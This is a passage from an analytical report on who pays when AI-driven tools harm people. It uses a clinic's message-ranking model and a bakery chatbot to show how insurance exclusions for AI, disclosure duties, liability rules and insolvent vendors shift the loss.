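The ISO forms exclude only generative AI, which Lyons describes as a system that is trained on data and can create content or responses. *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from Big "I", an association of insurance agents, contrasts this with ordinary AI, which processes data and makes decisions. A model that only puts messages in order seems to be the ordinary kind. However, the vendor may have built the feature by asking a large language model to score each message, and a language model can create content. The clinic's cover could therefore depend on an engineering choice it knows nothing about.

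The bakery's position is clearer and worse, because the website assistant that misled a customer with a nut allergy was generating text. If the bakery's policy has the ISO exclusion, its insurer has a strong argument for refusing the claim.

In 2025 Berkley introduced a much broader exclusion, which it calls "absolute", for policies covering directors and officers, professional errors and pension trustees. National Law Review reprints the wording, which excludes claims arising from the use of AI "by any person or entity" and from any product or service the policyholder uses that contains AI. The exclusion defines AI about as broadly as California's AB 316 does, so it would cover the ranking model. It has no exception for a policyholder that did not know about the AI. It even excludes claims over inadequate policies and procedures for AI, which is roughly what a patient alleges when arguing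 that a clinic should have looked for the AI.

Doctors have fared better with insurers so far. A patient's injury normally falls under malpractice insurance, and an executive of The Doctors Company, a large malpractice insurer, told Medical Economics (2025) that the company had no AI exclusion and would still defend a doctor if AI had played a part. EPIC (2026), an insurance broker unrelated to the privacy group of the same name, reviewed dozens of policies covering professional errors in healthcare and found that most did not mention AI, though some had general exclusions for technology failures. EPIC warns that harm from AI-assisted care may fall outside both malpractice insurance, as too technical, and technology insurance, as too clinical.

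#### What exclusions do to claims

AI exclusions in insurance policies give injured people a reason not to mention AI. *The End of 'Silent AI'?*, by the law firm Fenwick, explains that cover usually depends on the legal nature of the claim, not the technology behind it. In many American states, an insurer decides whether it must defend its customer mainly by reading the complaint. A patient who alleges only that a nurse opened a message two days late may keep the insurer involved, but if the patient proves that a model caused the delay, the clinic's insurance may not cover the judgment.

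The insurer can make its own enquiries, and it normally has to prove that an exclusion applies. Some deployers may first learn that they run AI from an insurer refusing to pay. Fenwick recommends keeping an inventory of AI uses so that a business can arrange the right cover, but the inventory would also make it easier for an insurer to prove that the exclusion applies.

Insurers may also ask about AI when a customer applies for a policy. A clinic that unknowingly uses AI and answers "none" in good faith has given a false answer. In many American states, an insurer can cancel a policy from the start over an honest mistake if the truth would have mattered to its decision. English law is close to a negligence standard. Under the Insurance Act 2015, a business must disclose material facts that it knows or that a reasonable search would have revealed. If its failure to disclose was not deliberate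 or reckless, the insurer may often reduce the payment instead of refusing it. Some UK insurers are starting to cover AI expressly, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*, while American insurers concentrate on exclusions.

### The clinic's bill under each rule

Suppose the patient's injury costs $500,000, and the clinic had promised replies only within two working days, so the claim depends on what the model did. The clinic can raise $300,000 before it becomes insolvent, and its insurance excludes AI. The vendor's liability to the clinic is capped at a year's fees, $12,000. The clinic recovers all of it and passes it on to the patient, who cannot prove a claim against the vendor directly. The table shows who bears the loss.

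| Rule | Clinic that ignored the release notes | Clinic that asked and got a false answer |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Clinic $300,000, vendor $12,000, patient $188,000 | Clinic $300,000, vendor $12,000, patient $188,000 |
| Negligence | Clinic $300,000, vendor $12,000, patient $188,000 | Patient $500,000 |
| Knowledge rule | Patient $500,000 | Patient $500,000 |
| Knowledge rule where a delivered notice counts | Clinic $300,000, vendor $12,000, patient $188,000 | Patient $500,000 |

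Wherever the clinic is liable, a policy without the exclusion would have meant full payment for the patient, with the insurer paying $488,000 and the vendor $12,000. With the exclusion, the insurer pays nothing, the clinic pays $300,000 and closes, and the patient goes without the remaining $188,000. So even strict liability gets this patient less than two-thirds of the $500,000.

The right-hand column could change if the vendor had lied, because the clinic might then escape the cap. Under strict liability, the clinic could claim the whole $500,000 from the vendor, and the patient would be paid in full. Under negligence, the clinic owes nothing, so it has no loss to claim and the vendor pays nothing despite having lied.

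The rule for deployers hardly matters to a patient who can prove a claim against a solvent vendor. The vendor owes the patient $500,000 whatever the clinic knew, and the cap is irrelevant. The rule could still matter to the clinic, especially if it has signed an indemnity.

### Vendors that cannot pay or that nobody can find

A bankrupt vendor may be unable to pay the patient, and it may also shut down the servers that hold the evidence. Suppose an American jury awards the patient $500,000 and assigns 80% of the fault to a vendor that cannot pay and 20% to the clinic. If the state applies joint and several liability, the patient can collect all $500,000 from the clinic. If each defendant owes only its own share, the clinic pays $100,000 and the patient loses the rest. Many states have rules in between, such as making a defendant liable for the full amount only if it bears more than half the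 fault.

Some states divide the missing share in proportion to fault. In *Paradise Valley Hospital v. Schlossman*, a 1983 California case that Nguyen and colleagues describe, one defendant could not pay, and the court raised the other two defendants' shares from 10% and 40% to 20% and 80%. Under the Uniform Comparative Fault Act, a 1977 model statute, an injured person who was partly at fault also takes on some of the missing share. If the patient were 10% at fault, the clinic 20% and the vendor 70%, the clinic would pay about $333,000 and the patient would lose about $167,000.

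Under the Directive, a solvent vendor owes the full amount even if the clinic's carelessness contributed to the injury, although the patient's own fault can reduce that amount. If the vendor is insolvent, the patient may be able to claim from another liable business, such as the maker of a defective component. If no liable business can pay, Article 8(5) allows but does not require member states to compensate the patient through a special scheme, preferably one not funded with public money.

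The company behind some shadow AI may be impossible to find. For example, an employee might install a free browser extension whose developer gives only an email address. If the extension harms a customer, the employer may be the only party worth suing. The customer will then have to rely on vicarious liability or show that the employer should have kept better control of its computers.

A compensation scheme like New Zealand's could avoid these problems. The country's public accident insurer covers injuries from medical treatment without proof of fault, and these can include injuries caused by a failure to treat someone in time. The clinic's patient could claim without knowing that a model had ranked the message. In return, people whose injuries the scheme covers generally cannot sue for compensation, so the clinic would not face such a claim and might never learn about the model.
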